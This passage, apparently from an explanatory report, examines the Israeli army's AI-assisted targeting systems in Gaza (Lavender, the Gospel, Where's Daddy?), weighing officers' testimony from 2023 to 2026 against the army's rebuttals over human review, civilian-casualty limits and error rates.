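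These designs would make different mistakes. A program that compares buildings might mark a warehouse because it resembles a weapons store. One that follows reports about a militant would tend to pick out the places where he spends his time, which Elliott expects would usually be his family's home. No public evidence shows which guess is right. Rehak says there is much less information about the Gospel than about Lavender, and Human Rights Watch reports a score and a threshold for Lavender but neither for the Gospel.

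### Where's Daddy?: finding a marked man at home

Where's Daddy? was one of several tracking programs, according to the officers. Almost everyone in Gaza had a private house, so the army's surveillance systems could automatically link a person with an address. The programs tracked thousands of people at once and sent automatic alerts when they entered their homes. Officers added people to the programs from lists that other software had produced, which one source described as "copy-paste".

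A rule that compares a phone's position with a stored address could do all of this without artificial intelligence. But such a rule tracks a phone, which may not be with the man the army is looking for. Abraham's sources said that people lend phones to relatives and friends, or lose them. B. said that Lavender's most common error arose when an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and that the army then bombed that person at home with his family.

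A phone's location is also uncertain. The network can estimate it from the towers the phone can reach, and some phones reveal their satellite position. Human Rights Watch judges that neither method is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. It adds that Israel's power cut and the damage to Gaza's phone network made tower data worse.

An alert can also go out of date before the strike. Abraham quotes an officer who understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., but by then the man had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

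### Estimating who else is inside

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars, intelligence staff estimated collateral damage by spending a long time checking how many people were in a house. After October 2023, software did most of this work with a short calculation. It estimated how many people had lived in the house before the war from the building's size and a list of residents, then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left. The result was not always a whole number. If half the neighbourhood had gone, for example, the software counted a house with ten residents as having five.

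The estimated share of residents who had left apparently came from a tool that used phone locations to show how far each of Gaza's 620 blocks had emptied. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told The New York Times that it was "not a 100 percent perfect system" but gave the information needed for a decision. Gaza had 2.3 million residents and about 1.04 million phone subscriptions, so each phone had to represent more than two people on average. Depending on how the software treated phones that stopped sending a signal, it could have counted someone with a dead battery as having left.

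In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what may be part of the underlying data in the source code of the army's public evacuation website. For each block, the data included population figures that matched a census about ten years old, population movements, the army's presence, a running count of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or what the army used it for. If planners did rely on it, their starting population figures were already about a decade out of date when people began to flee.

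Even a correct figure for a neighbourhood can be wrong for every house in it. Suppose that ten houses had ten residents each and that half the residents have left. The software counts five people per house. But families tend to leave or stay together, so five houses might be empty and the other five full. Where's Daddy? sends an alert when a targeted man comes home, and he is more likely to come home to a house where his family still lives. The alerts therefore tend to come from the full houses, where the software would report four civilians alongside the target when there are nine.

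The estimate could decide whether a strike went ahead. B. said that for a time the army permitted five civilian deaths for each junior target, and the strike in this example would fall within that limit on paper. The estimate is even further below the true number if displaced relatives have moved in. One source told Abraham that the model "was not connected to reality" and that the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

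The army says it assesses each strike individually, using all reasonably available information. Sylvia sees no reason to doubt the accuracy of its estimates, given how sophisticated Israeli intelligence is. But that intelligence only improves an estimate if somebody uses it on the house in question, and the sources said the army stopped watching individual homes to save time. The officer who heard families through their phones or calls had much better information than this calculation could provide, and by his own account he cleared the strikes anyway.

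### How an error passes down the chain

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies military technology, argues that Lavender and Where's Daddy? together automate the stages that armies call find, fix, track and target (Schwarz, in *Gaza war*). In the officers' account, each tool takes the previous tool's output as its starting point. Consider an invented rescue worker who buys a second-hand phone that once belonged to a Hamas fighter:

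- The surveillance archive attaches the fighter's old calls and contacts to the rescue worker.
- Lavender gives him a high score. A stricter threshold would not help, because the score is right for the phone's history and wrong for the man.
- An officer listens for a male voice and hears one.
- Where's Daddy? waits for the phone to enter the rescue worker's home. It has no information about whether he belongs on the list.
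- The occupancy software halves the number of people in his house because half his neighbours have fled.

The army's rules would stop this mistake at the third step, where an analyst must examine the evidence independently before anyone treats the man as a target. If the analyst only checks his sex, the later tools cannot detect the mistake, because they deal with where he is and who is with him.

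Errors also add up across the steps, so the success rate of the first tool alone would overstate how often a strike hit a militant. Suppose the software is right about a man's membership 90% of the time, the phone is still his 90% of the time, and he is still at home when the bomb falls 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, all three conditions hold only about 73% of the time. The first figure is close to what officers report for Lavender, but the other two are invented.

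The Gospel's suggested targets reportedly include the family homes of suspected militants, so if Lavender marked a man by mistake, the Gospel might also suggest his house. An analyst could then mistake the two suggestions for independent confirmation when both came from the same phone records. It is not publicly known whether the two systems share data in this way.

An army can discover such mistakes by checking whom a strike killed, and Sylvia argues that the findings should be used to correct the software. Without them, he writes, a model will repeat its errors and may get worse as conditions change. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped these checks for junior militants marked with AI, and that the sources themselves often did not know whether the target had died. The rescue worker would stay in the records as a militant, and if anyone later retrained the software on those records,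 it would learn to treat his habits as signs of a militant.

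## What do Israeli intelligence officers say happened in the strike process?

Nearly everything the public knows about how officers used Lavender and the Gospel comes from interviews that Abraham published in November 2023, April 2024 and September 2026, the last in a film he made with Rachel Szor. All the witnesses are anonymous. They held different posts, and some were describing earlier wars, so the weight of a statement depends on who made it and what they could have seen.

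### November 2023: seven sources on the Gospel

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including people from military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza.

The source closest to the software had worked in the targeting directorate that Kochavi set up. He said staff there prepared targets automatically and followed a checklist, with "no time to delve deep into the target", and felt judged by how many they produced. A former intelligence officer, who supplied the phrase in the headline, said the emphasis was on quantity. He said a person looks over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. This was an early public description of cursory approval, four months before the officers' accounts of Lavender, but he had already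 left and did not say how long the review took.

The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, after 35 days of war. That is about 430 a day, roughly three times the pace of the 2021 campaign. Sources who had served in earlier wars said that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the army had run out of targets of military value within ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. Their account is hard to reconcile with Kochavi's claim that the army attacked only half of its new targets in 2021, unless the other half had little military value.

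In 2023 the army did not run out of targets, and +972 Magazine suggests that the Gospel may be the reason. The army said on 2 November that the Gospel helped to produce targets "at a fast pace". But the 15,000 is a count of attacks, and neither the army nor the sources said how many of the targets came from the Gospel. The pace of attacks also slowed. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) gives a total of more than 22,000 by mid-December, so there were about 7,000 in the next five weeks, which included a week of truce.

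The Gospel is a poor explanation for some of the early bombing. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days were power targets, such as high-rises and public buildings. Three sources who had planned or carried out such strikes in the past said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One veteran of earlier offensives said the instruction was to look for high-rises with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". If so, people decided what kind of building to hit before looking for a military reason, even if software sped up the search.

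Five of the seven sources said that the file on a private home included an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. A general directive set the limit. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could attack any target with an estimate of five civilian deaths or fewer. A security official who had worked on strikes in earlier wars said that in his time, a strike on the home of a junior Hamas member would not always have been approved even at that level. He thought the army could now mark any operative's home, but he presented this as his understanding, not something he had seen.

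### April 2024: six officers on Lavender

The six officers behind Abraham's report on Lavender were better placed to describe the war, because all of them had served in it and had used AI to generate human targets. Abraham identifies five of them by letter. A. and B. worked in target operation rooms, and B. was a senior officer who had used Lavender himself. C. had used several of the automated programs. Abraham describes D. and E. only as intelligence sources. He attributes many other statements to "one source", who could be any of the six.

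The Guardian published its own report on Lavender in the same week, but its witnesses were the same officers, whose accounts +972 had shared with it, according to Fortune (2024). In the version that Ednews reprinted, Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets "at one stage", which fits B.'s remark that the number was a peak.

Not every claim has six people behind it:

| Claim | Who made it | What they were placed to know |
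|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | B. had used the system |
| A name took about 20 seconds | B. | His own work |
| The only required check was that the target was male | More than one officer | B. did the check himself |
| Junior suspects were killed only with unguided bombs | Three officers | C. had used the automated programs |
| The limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior suspect | B. said 15 and A. said 20 | Both worked in target operation rooms |
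| The army accepted over 100 civilian deaths for a commander | B. and others | B. knew the estimate for one strike |
| A house was bombed when the target was not inside | Three officers | They had witnessed such a case |

None of the officers could see the whole campaign. The 20-second figure is one man's account of his own shifts, and other teams may have worked differently. Officers also said they often never learned whom a strike had killed, so their testimony is better evidence of the procedure than of its results. They mostly describe rules and habits and seldom a particular strike, which may reflect Abraham's interests. He told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that his work concentrates on "the protocol itself", while other Israeli media tend to look at what individual soldiers did.

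Some of the witnesses defended the practices they described. B. said he trusted the statistical approach more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another source thought officers should use their time to verify senior commanders and accept a margin of error for everyone else. People who defend a practice have little reason to invent it, which makes the core of the story more credible.

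### One junior suspect, from mark to strike

No officer describes what happened to a named junior suspect at every stage, so this sequence combines several accounts. It starts with a change of policy. In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the army's lawyers would allow it to kill at home, even with civilians around him. There were only a few dozen such targets, and for each one officers cross-checked the evidence of his rank, found his address and contact details, and established when he was at home.

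After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. The sources say it then turned to Lavender to find these men because nobody could build tens of thousands of cases by hand.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had picked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then gave officers blanket permission to adopt its lists. From then on, sources said, officers were to treat Lavender's selection of a man more or less as an order, without having to ask why it had chosen him or look at the raw intelligence.

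A sample of several hundred can be used to estimate an average error rate, but not to identify which tenth of the names on an officer's screen are wrong. The estimate also holds only for the threshold in use at the time, and B. says the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets. The officers who spoke to Abraham do not mention a second sample.

**Accepting the nomination.** When Lavender marked someone as a junior operative, an officer such as B. had to check that the target was male. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name meant that the software had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and did dozens a day. Officers made more checks at first, but dropped the extra ones once they came to believe that Lavender was usually right. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human,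 apart from being a stamp of approval".

In B.'s fuller account, the 20 seconds cover only the acceptance of a nomination. Once he had confirmed that the target was a man, there was permission to bomb, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". So at least one more check came before the strike, but it was about the other people in the house, not whether the man was a fighter. The 20 seconds are often quoted as if they were all the human attention a strike received. Abraham encourages this reading in his introduction, where the officer spends them "before authorizing a bombing".

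**Putting him under watch.** Somebody then had to add the man to a tracking program such as "Where's Daddy?" Fairly junior officers could do this. One source said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said it made sense to him at the time, but looking back it seemed "a serious decision". This is one of the clearest examples in the testimony of a person using his own discretion.

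A. said that the army bombed operatives in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option", because a family home was much easier to hit than a man on the move. Several sources added that usually nobody was fighting from these houses. They acknowledged that Hamas operates among civilians and runs tunnels under hospitals and schools, but they saw the bombing of homes as the army's own choice.

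The accounts differ on what happened when the man entered his house. In the sources' general description, the program alerted a targeting officer, who then marked the house for bombing. B. made the process sound more automatic. He said officers "put everything into automated systems" and a marked man became a target as soon as he was at home. He may have left out a step that had become routine.

**Choosing the bomb.** Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects because precise ones were expensive and in short supply. An unguided bomb would usually bring down the entire house. One source said this accidentally protected some people in high-rises, where the army would have needed an expensive bomb that destroys a single floor and did not consider a junior suspect worth one. In a building of a few storeys, the suspect and everyone else inside could be killed.

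**Counting the civilians.** Software estimated how many other people were in the house, and an officer compared the number with the current limit. A. said the limit was 20 for most of his service and that the army later lowered it. B. said it was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. He said the limit of five made it "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not strike an operative whose whole family was at home. He also said that in the first week officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage", so the early limit of 15 may not have restrained them much.

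The two men could both be right if they worked in different rooms or at different times. They agree on the more important point, that the limit was a fixed number. The sources say nobody weighed the value of killing a particular man against the deaths of his neighbours, and A. said that in practice proportionality "did not exist". The army says it assesses every target individually.

For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, an American general who helped to run the air war against Islamic State. Gersten said in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians was outside normal procedure and needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. When the target was a low-level commander, he said, the number of civilian deaths allowed was usually zero.

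B. said that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his team had marked. By then the alert could be hours old. One source told Abraham that officers sometimes confirmed the man's location again before the attack, and at other times reasoned that he had been there in the last few hours and went ahead. Three sources had seen a case in which the army destroyed a family's home and later found that the target had not been inside. One said this had happened to him "many times".

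Several people act after Lavender marks a man and before the bomb explodes: the officer who checks that the target is male, whoever adds him to the tracker, the officer who receives the alert, the one who compares the civilian estimate with the limit, and the aircrew. Only the first has to answer a question that bears on whether the man is a fighter, and that officer can answer it by listening to a voice.

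### Commanders: fewer targets, far higher limits

The army handled senior commanders differently. Officers still spent time verifying them, and still checked afterwards whether the strike had killed them. The number of civilians it would accept was also much higher. D. said there was a set calculation: "how many for a brigade commander, how many for a battalion commander". The sources gave three examples:

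- On 17 October 2023, the army bombed Al-Bureij refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. One source said that the army had authorised the killing of about 300 civilians, on the basis of an imprecise location. A resident said that 16 to 18 houses were destroyed, and a paramedic counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day.
- On 2 December, it bombed Shuja'iya in an attempt to kill Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander. B. said "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians", and that for him this crossed a red line.
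- In mid-December, it destroyed a high-rise in Rafah to try to kill Mohammed Shabaneh, the commander of the Rafah Brigade. A source said that dozens of civilians died.

E. remembered a lower ceiling, in "the high double-digits, if not low triple-digits", which would cover the strike on Farhat but hardly the one on Nofal. The IDF says it never authorised a strike aimed only at a single commander when it expected the strike to endanger more than 100 people, which directly contradicts B.

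As far as the testimony shows, none of these three strikes depended on Lavender. The army knew who the men were and wanted them dead, and people approved the civilian toll in advance. The officers therefore report the most human attention to the target in some of the deadliest single attacks they describe.

### When did officers approve names in bulk?

The officers disagree about timing, and this affects how many deaths bulk approval could explain. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. The army then stopped, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. But the blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. If both dates are right, officers received the permission just as the mass strikes were ending.

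Other sources put the peak later. They said that "several thousand" people went into the tracking programs in the first two weeks: members of Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One of them said that everyone Lavender had marked, "tens of thousands" of people, was added a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades were entering Gaza. He said the list even included some minors.

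The later date seems more likely. C. said that if a strike fell through, officers moved straight on to the next target because there were "another 36,000 waiting", which makes sense only if the full list was in use. E. may have been speaking for his own unit, or using "a week or two" loosely.

Even on the later date, the army cannot have worked through most of the list quickly. If it struck at an even pace, about 9,000 of its first 15,000 targets came after the blanket permission, and these also included tunnels, rocket launchers and high-rises. Unless a great many marked men shared houses, the army had attacked well under a quarter of the 37,000 by 10 November. The 37,000 are the people the army exposed to attack, and writers who use the figure as a count of strikes or deaths are mistaken.

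The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. Most homes in Gaza were also damaged or destroyed by then and most people had fled, so records linking a man to a house were much less useful.

### September 2026: what *NAZA* adds

The 24 soldiers interviewed in *NAZA* range from technicians to members of elite units, according to The Film Verdict. The film trade magazine Screen Daily says some of them supplied intelligence or technical expertise to the people who ordered strikes. The film's directors go further, writing in +972 Magazine that the witnesses include those who calculated the expected deaths in each house and "repeatedly gave the green light" to bomb families. Their roles matter because a technician may know exactly how a program works without knowing how carefully a commander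 read its output.

At least some of these witnesses had appeared in print before. Abraham and Szor say they began the interviews about three years before the premiere and published some of the testimony almost immediately in +972, Local Call and The Guardian. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) likewise says the film draws on earlier investigative reporting. The directors do not identify which reports, presumably to protect the sources, so it is likely but not certain that some of the six Lavender officers are among the 24. Because the groups of seven, six and 24 may overlap, the total number of witnesses could be anywhere from 24 to 37, and a claim that appears in both the film and an earlier report may come from the same person.

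The film may have more evidence behind it than its interviews. The directors told Screen Daily that they had checked every allegation "multiple times with multiple individuals". The army dismissed the 24 as junior officers. The Guardian, which produced the film, called that description false and said the investigation rested on classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Maariv.

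The film's main addition is the scale of the phone hacking. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports that officers described an AI-assisted system that identified targets with data from thousands of hacked phones. They said the army could order a strike solely because a child's phone had picked up the words "daddy's home". The officers who spoke in 2024 described software that detected when a man entered his house, but they did not mention speech. If the new account is accurate, the evidence in such a case that the target was at home was also evidence that a child was with him.

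The film's account of how the army chose the phones is close to what the six officers said about Lavender, which the film also names. As the Chinese magazine article *被指控“叛国”的以色列导演，拍到了什么？* (徐, 2026) relates the account, a program studied the calling patterns of known Hamas members and searched tens of thousands of monitored phones for similar patterns. The army then attacked the owners of the matching phones at night.

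**Approvals.** In 2024 the officers said more about how little they checked than about what they knew when they approved a strike. The film has more on what they knew. The officer who said he had known in hundreds of cases that a family was at home, and had cleared the bombing anyway, gave the directors a reason: "You understand that the objective is to destroy." The directors, Abraham and Szor, argue that intelligence staff could not plead ignorance as a pilot might, because they had heard and seen the families. Abraham and Szor hold strong views about the war, but their reading follows closely from what this officer said about himself.

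**Civilian estimates.** The highest figure for expected civilian deaths rises from about 300 to 500. According to 徐, a source said the army once approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians in order to kill one Hamas operative. Abraham told Balmer that "sometimes it can be 500", which implies it happened more than once. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the army denies ever approving such a strike.

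Most of the lower figures had been reported before. Szor told Screen Daily that with 40,000 targets, and permission to kill at least 20 civilians with each, the system was "going to destroy this place". She was giving an illustration, but her numbers are close to the 37,000 targets and 20 civilians per target that the officers reported in 2024. Both accounts also include homes destroyed while the intended target was elsewhere.

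The film puts the error rate the army considered acceptable at 15 percent, while the 2024 sources said 10 percent. The two figures could describe different periods, thresholds or definitions of a mistake. Applied to 37,000 people, a 15 percent rate would mean about 5,600 were wrongly marked, compared with 3,700 at 10 percent.

Abraham told the magazine that the issue was that the army had killed civilians "in a calculated way, with full knowledge", not the error rate. This differs from the charge that made Lavender famous. B. described an officer who passed on the software's choice because he knew almost nothing about the man it had marked, whereas the officer who listened to families at home knew a great deal and approved the strikes himself.

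## What does the Israeli army say, and where do the accounts contradict each other?

Since April 2024 the Israeli army has published a series of replies to the officers who described Lavender and the Gospel. Its main point throughout has been that people identify targets and commanders decide whether to strike them. In November 2023 the army presented the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly, but it now presents both systems as research aids.

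### How the wording changed

On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Hamas attack, the army published an article about its targeting directorate. DefenseMirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* (2023) quotes the army as saying that the Gospel "produces a recommendation for the researcher", with the goal of a "complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person". Van der Hoeven's *AI picks targets in Gaza war* reports that the army also wrote of a "target factory" that had run around the clock since the war began. In the same weeks, the army told The Times of Israel that AI and automated tools helped it to "produce reliable targets quickly and accurately", and Ynetnews reported that Military Intelligence had tripled its target bank.

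People were part of the process even then. The army said hundreds of soldiers were working on new targets, and according to OPB's summary of the November article, a human analyst decides whether to pass a recommendation on. A complete match between the software and the analyst is still an odd goal if the analyst is supposed to check the software. It may only mean that the software should be as accurate as a good analyst. But if the army measured success by how often the two agreed, an analyst who kept rejecting recommendations would have lowered the score.

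The army made its broadest denial in April 2024, in a reply to The Guardian. It wrote that it had no AI for identifying militants, and none that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database". This is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture fourteen months earlier, about a system that ranked Palestinians by their resemblance to known Hamas operatives. The army might answer that Yoav's system was not Lavender, that the army had stopped using it, or that ranking people is different from predicting what they are. It made none of these arguments in its two longest statements on the subject, the explanation of June 2024 and a reply to The New York Times in January 2025. It also did not repeat its April denial of having such AI in those statements.

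In the June explanation, the IDF no longer writes of producing targets. It says the Gospel "suggests" that an analyst focus on certain objects, and that a suggestion "cannot be solely relied upon". It applies the same rule to a person's presence in Lavender, and adds that neither tool generates intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise have reached. That would be true in a narrow sense even of the system the officers describe, because an analyst could in principle read every record behind a man's score, though no staff could do this for everyone in Gaza. The army last updated the text in October 2026 without marking which passages it changed, so readers cannot safely date the wording to 2024.

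The IDF (2025) conceded most in its reply to The New York Times, which had quoted three officers as saying that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The army answered that it was "currently unaware of such occurrences" and that they would breach its protocols, but it did not say that they had never happened. It pointed out that the officers were three of more than a hundred interviewees, and suggested that they might not have known about later checks by commanders.

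In the same reply, the army also acknowledged that it had changed its operational rules after 7 October. It called the newspaper's account of how it used neighbourhood evacuation rates to estimate civilian deaths "partial and flawed", but did not deny using those rates. It accepted that certain methods for estimating casualties had not been feasible in some phases of the war, but said this did not violate the law. The army and the officers give fairly similar accounts of these practices, but disagree about how often they occurred and whether they were justified.

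The Israeli army told The Washington Post, in a statement that the NZ Herald reprinted, that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate. But it has not published an error rate for either system.

The IDF responded more bluntly to *NAZA* in 2026. On 11 September, the day after the premiere, it "categorically" rejected the allegations, said that only humans select targets and approve strikes, and reminded the interviewees that soldiers who witness a violation of the law must report it. A longer, seven-point rebuttal followed on 1 October. In November the army's top lawyer, Major General Itai Ofir, called the film's war crimes allegations disconnected from reality (Ben Kimon, 2026, *‘The film distorts reality’*).

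### The seven stages

The most detailed official account of how a strike comes about dates from 24 September 2026, when an unnamed military official briefed an Israeli broadcaster. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) lists seven stages. Most of them match the usual sequence of a planned strike, but the official added a last check before the attack and a review after it:

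1. Intelligence analysis: analysts cross-reference material from different sources.
2. Intelligence verification: a different intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate the person or object for targeting.
3. Operational planning: staff from outside intelligence take over.
4. Legal review: independent military lawyers can attach conditions to the plan or send it back.
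5. Command decision: an operational commander approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Real-time assessment: staff check new surveillance or intelligence just before the strike, and may change the plan or cancel it.
7. Post-strike review: a separate unit assesses the result and reports on it.

Lavender and the Gospel belong to the first stage. The dispute over cursory approval is mainly about the second stage, where an officer is supposed to check the first stage's results for mistakes. The official did not tell i24NEWS how long this officer spends on each name or what evidence he sees.

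The third and fourth stages could in principle catch a misidentified man, but they mainly deal with the weapon, the timing and whether the plan is lawful. It is also unclear how many lawyers were available. Mark Zlochin, a critic of the film, writes in The Jewish Chronicle that the army deployed around 100 within hours of the October attack. Tal Mimran, who defends the army's process, estimates that there were at most 50 on a rotating watch, according to Christopher Elliott in Opinio Juris.

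The stages may also be less separate than the official described. Mimran and his colleague Gal Dahan write that another AI tool, Fire Factory, combines target development with the analysis of which weapons to use, which are roughly the official's second and third stages. Elliott thinks merging them removes an important safeguard, since the staff who choose a weapon should not also be deciding whom to kill. Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied under the article that intelligence and operations staff should work closely together, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. Cox was defending the Israeli army, but if he is right about how targeting staffs work, intelligence officers may see more of the later stages than the official said.

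The seventh stage contradicts what Abraham's sources said in 2024, that the army had stopped checking the results of strikes on junior suspects. According to Ben Kimon, the army said in its October rebuttal that it does assess the aftermath of its strikes, and that these assessments had led to reviews of "hundreds of incidents". Elsewhere it has said that its targeting missions number in the tens of thousands, so it could have reviewed hundreds of incidents without checking whether most of the junior suspects it bombed were the right men.

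### "They saw only the first stage"

The official's first main reply was that every interviewee in *NAZA* had served in the first stage and had no access to the others. "Analysts don't sit at his table," the official said of the commander who makes the decision. An analyst might see a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis. Planners might later aim at a smaller part of the building, choose a different weapon or time, or use newer evacuation data, and the estimate would fall.

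The official's answer is reasonable for some of the testimony, since someone who sees only a preliminary estimate may not know what the commander finally authorised. It is much weaker on Lavender. Whether a man is a fighter is decided in the first two stages, so the people who worked there are the right people to ask how carefully anyone checked. An analyst might still not know that a second officer had examined the evidence afterwards. But B., who spent 20 seconds on each name, was accepting the names himself, which looks more like the second stage than the first. The official was responding to the film, not to B.'s earlier account.

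The army's statements about the interviewees were also inconsistent. On 11 September it said that nobody could verify whether they had served in the army, or in what role, but it also referred to "junior-level soldiers". Thirteen days later the official placed all of them in one stage of a seven-stage process. He may have inferred this from what they described on screen, but the army says it cannot identify them.

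The Guardian rejected this description on 1 October. *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) reports the newspaper's statement that the participants included people involved in intelligence, operations and final authorisation. Zlochin counters with the filmmakers' remark that most of their witnesses were intelligence officers "working behind screens". That is a fair point about the film's balance, but "most" leaves room for a few who authorised strikes. The Guardian and the official contradict each other, and viewers cannot tell which is right because the film hides the witnesses' faces and alters their voices.

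### Permitted deaths, or a reason to call a general?

The official also denied that the army set one number of permitted civilian deaths for junior suspects and another for commanders. He said the interviewee had "likely" confused a limit on casualties with an authorisation threshold, above which a more senior officer has to approve the strike.

The army had made the same argument in January 2025, in response to a report that commanders could endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It said its rules may change who can approve an attack as the expected harm rises, a practice it called standard in Western armies, but that commanders must always judge each strike individually.

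Suppose a colonel may approve strikes with an estimate of up to 20 civilian deaths, and a general must approve anything higher. By the army's account, the colonel must still decide whether killing the target is worth the deaths of three neighbours, and refuse if it is not. By the officers' account, any estimate up to 20 amounted to permission. The order would contain the same number either way. An officer who saw only the order could easily misread it, as the official suggests, but it is equally possible that the colonel never deliberated.

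Some of the earlier testimony fits either reading. B. complained that a limit of five made it hard to attack men at home. If five was only a threshold, his team could have asked a more senior officer, but perhaps nobody thought a junior suspect worth the trouble. Other statements fit the army's reading less well. Sources said in November 2023 that a general directive let officers attack any target at or below the number, and A.'s remark that proportionality "did not exist" in practice is a claim about what happened below the threshold.

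### The disputed claims, one by one

| Disputed point | What officers say | What the army says | Do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people for likely membership of an armed group | A database that cross-references existing intelligence; in April 2024 the army denied using any AI that predicts who is a terrorist | Yes, about prediction. The word "database" alone could cover a system that also stores scores. |
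| Whether inclusion was enough for targeting | Yes for junior suspects, once an officer had checked that the target was male | No. This would breach protocol, and in January 2025 the army knew of no such cases | Mostly written rules against practice |
| Independent checks | About 20 seconds a name, with no duty to read the evidence | An analyst must examine the evidence, and an authorised officer must approve the target | Written rules against practice |
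| Fixed civilian allowances | 15 or 20 for a junior suspect and over 100 for a commander; 200 for a senior commander in the film | Thresholds only determine how senior the approving officer must be | They may mean the same numbers, but disagree about whether anyone weighed the strikes below them |
| The 500-civilian strike | The army approved one | The army never planned, approved or carried out one | Yes |
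| Who decides | A person, who treated Lavender's choice almost as an order | Analysts identify targets and commanders approve strikes | No, on who gives the approval. The officers are describing how much that approval meant. |

In April 2024, Elliott argued that the army was correctly describing what its tools were designed to do and how targeting was supposed to work, while the sources were describing how people used the tools during the war. He also noted that the army had not explicitly denied the reported 20-second checks of targets.

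The wording of the October 2026 rebuttal supports his reading. Three of its seven points concern "binding IDF directives", which, according to the army, distinguish fighters from civilians, have never automatically authorised strikes putting a fixed number of civilians at risk, and do not permit officers to disregard civilians who stay behind after an evacuation warning. An officer can ignore a directive, so all three points could be true even if much of the testimony is true as well. Other points are about events. For example, the army says it has never approved a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians, which a single counterexample would disprove.

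The accounts still conflict over whether officers had permission to depart from the written procedure. The officers say the army gave them blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists. If so, they were following orders that had overridden the procedure. The army's position is consistent with individual officers having skipped steps, but not with a general permission to do so, unless that permission was informal. The army's published explanation does not address the claim of blanket permission.

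The army's denials about AI also depend heavily on a few adverbs. It says that AI has never "independently" selected targets, that its tools do not select them "autonomously", and that a suggestion cannot be "solely" relied upon. These statements could all be true even if a person did very little. An officer who listened for a male voice before accepting a name had, strictly speaking, relied on something besides Lavender. He would still have broken the army's rule that analysts must examine the evidence themselves, so that rule is the better one to hold the army to.

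Evidence that officers often rejected proposed strikes would support the army's account. In Ynetnews' *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, officials said that every officer in the process could halt or object to a strike. Mimran likewise says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send back targets the software has proposed. Hundreds of rejections are few compared with tens of thousands of missions, though the officials may have meant a limited period. More importantly, these targets were rejected to protect civilians and hostages. The rejections suggest that commanders exercised some judgement over whether to strike, but they do not show how often an analyst concluded that a man Lavender had marked was not a fighter.

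### One strike, 500 civilians

The army and the film contradict each other most clearly over an interviewee's statement that "there was approval for 500", reported in Ynetnews' *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). He says this after describing an on-screen map of a neighbourhood where a user could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. The army called the statement "completely false" and told readers to judge the rest of the film accordingly.

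A senior pilot who formerly commanded the Ramat David air base backed the army. The newspaper calls him Col. A., but he is not Abraham's source A. He told Eichner (2026), in *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, that civilian risk is assessed at every stage of planning, and he disputed that anyone had approved the strike. He has experience with a part of the process that most of the film's witnesses don't, but he is also defending his own service.

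The first-stage argument might explain the claim if the interviewee saw an early estimate of 500 and wrongly believed that a commander had accepted it. The film gives no target, date or place that would let anyone check. The claim is therefore among the weakest in the film and should carry less weight than the accounts of Lavender, in which several officers describe a routine.

However, the army also makes the weak argument that nobody has seriously alleged that an Israeli strike killed anything like 500 people. This is only partly relevant, because the interviewee was describing an estimate made before a strike, and the army itself told The New York Times that the estimate is what matters, "and not in hindsight".

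The army's earlier denial about strikes expected to endanger more than 100 people is limited to attacks that "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander". In the same passage, the army acknowledged attacking senior figures while they were with lower-ranking militants in important military infrastructure, despite the possibility of multiple casualties. If the army classes the attempt to kill Wisam Farhat as an attack on infrastructure or on several militants, its denial does not cover the strike B. described.

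### Criticism of *NAZA* and the replies to it

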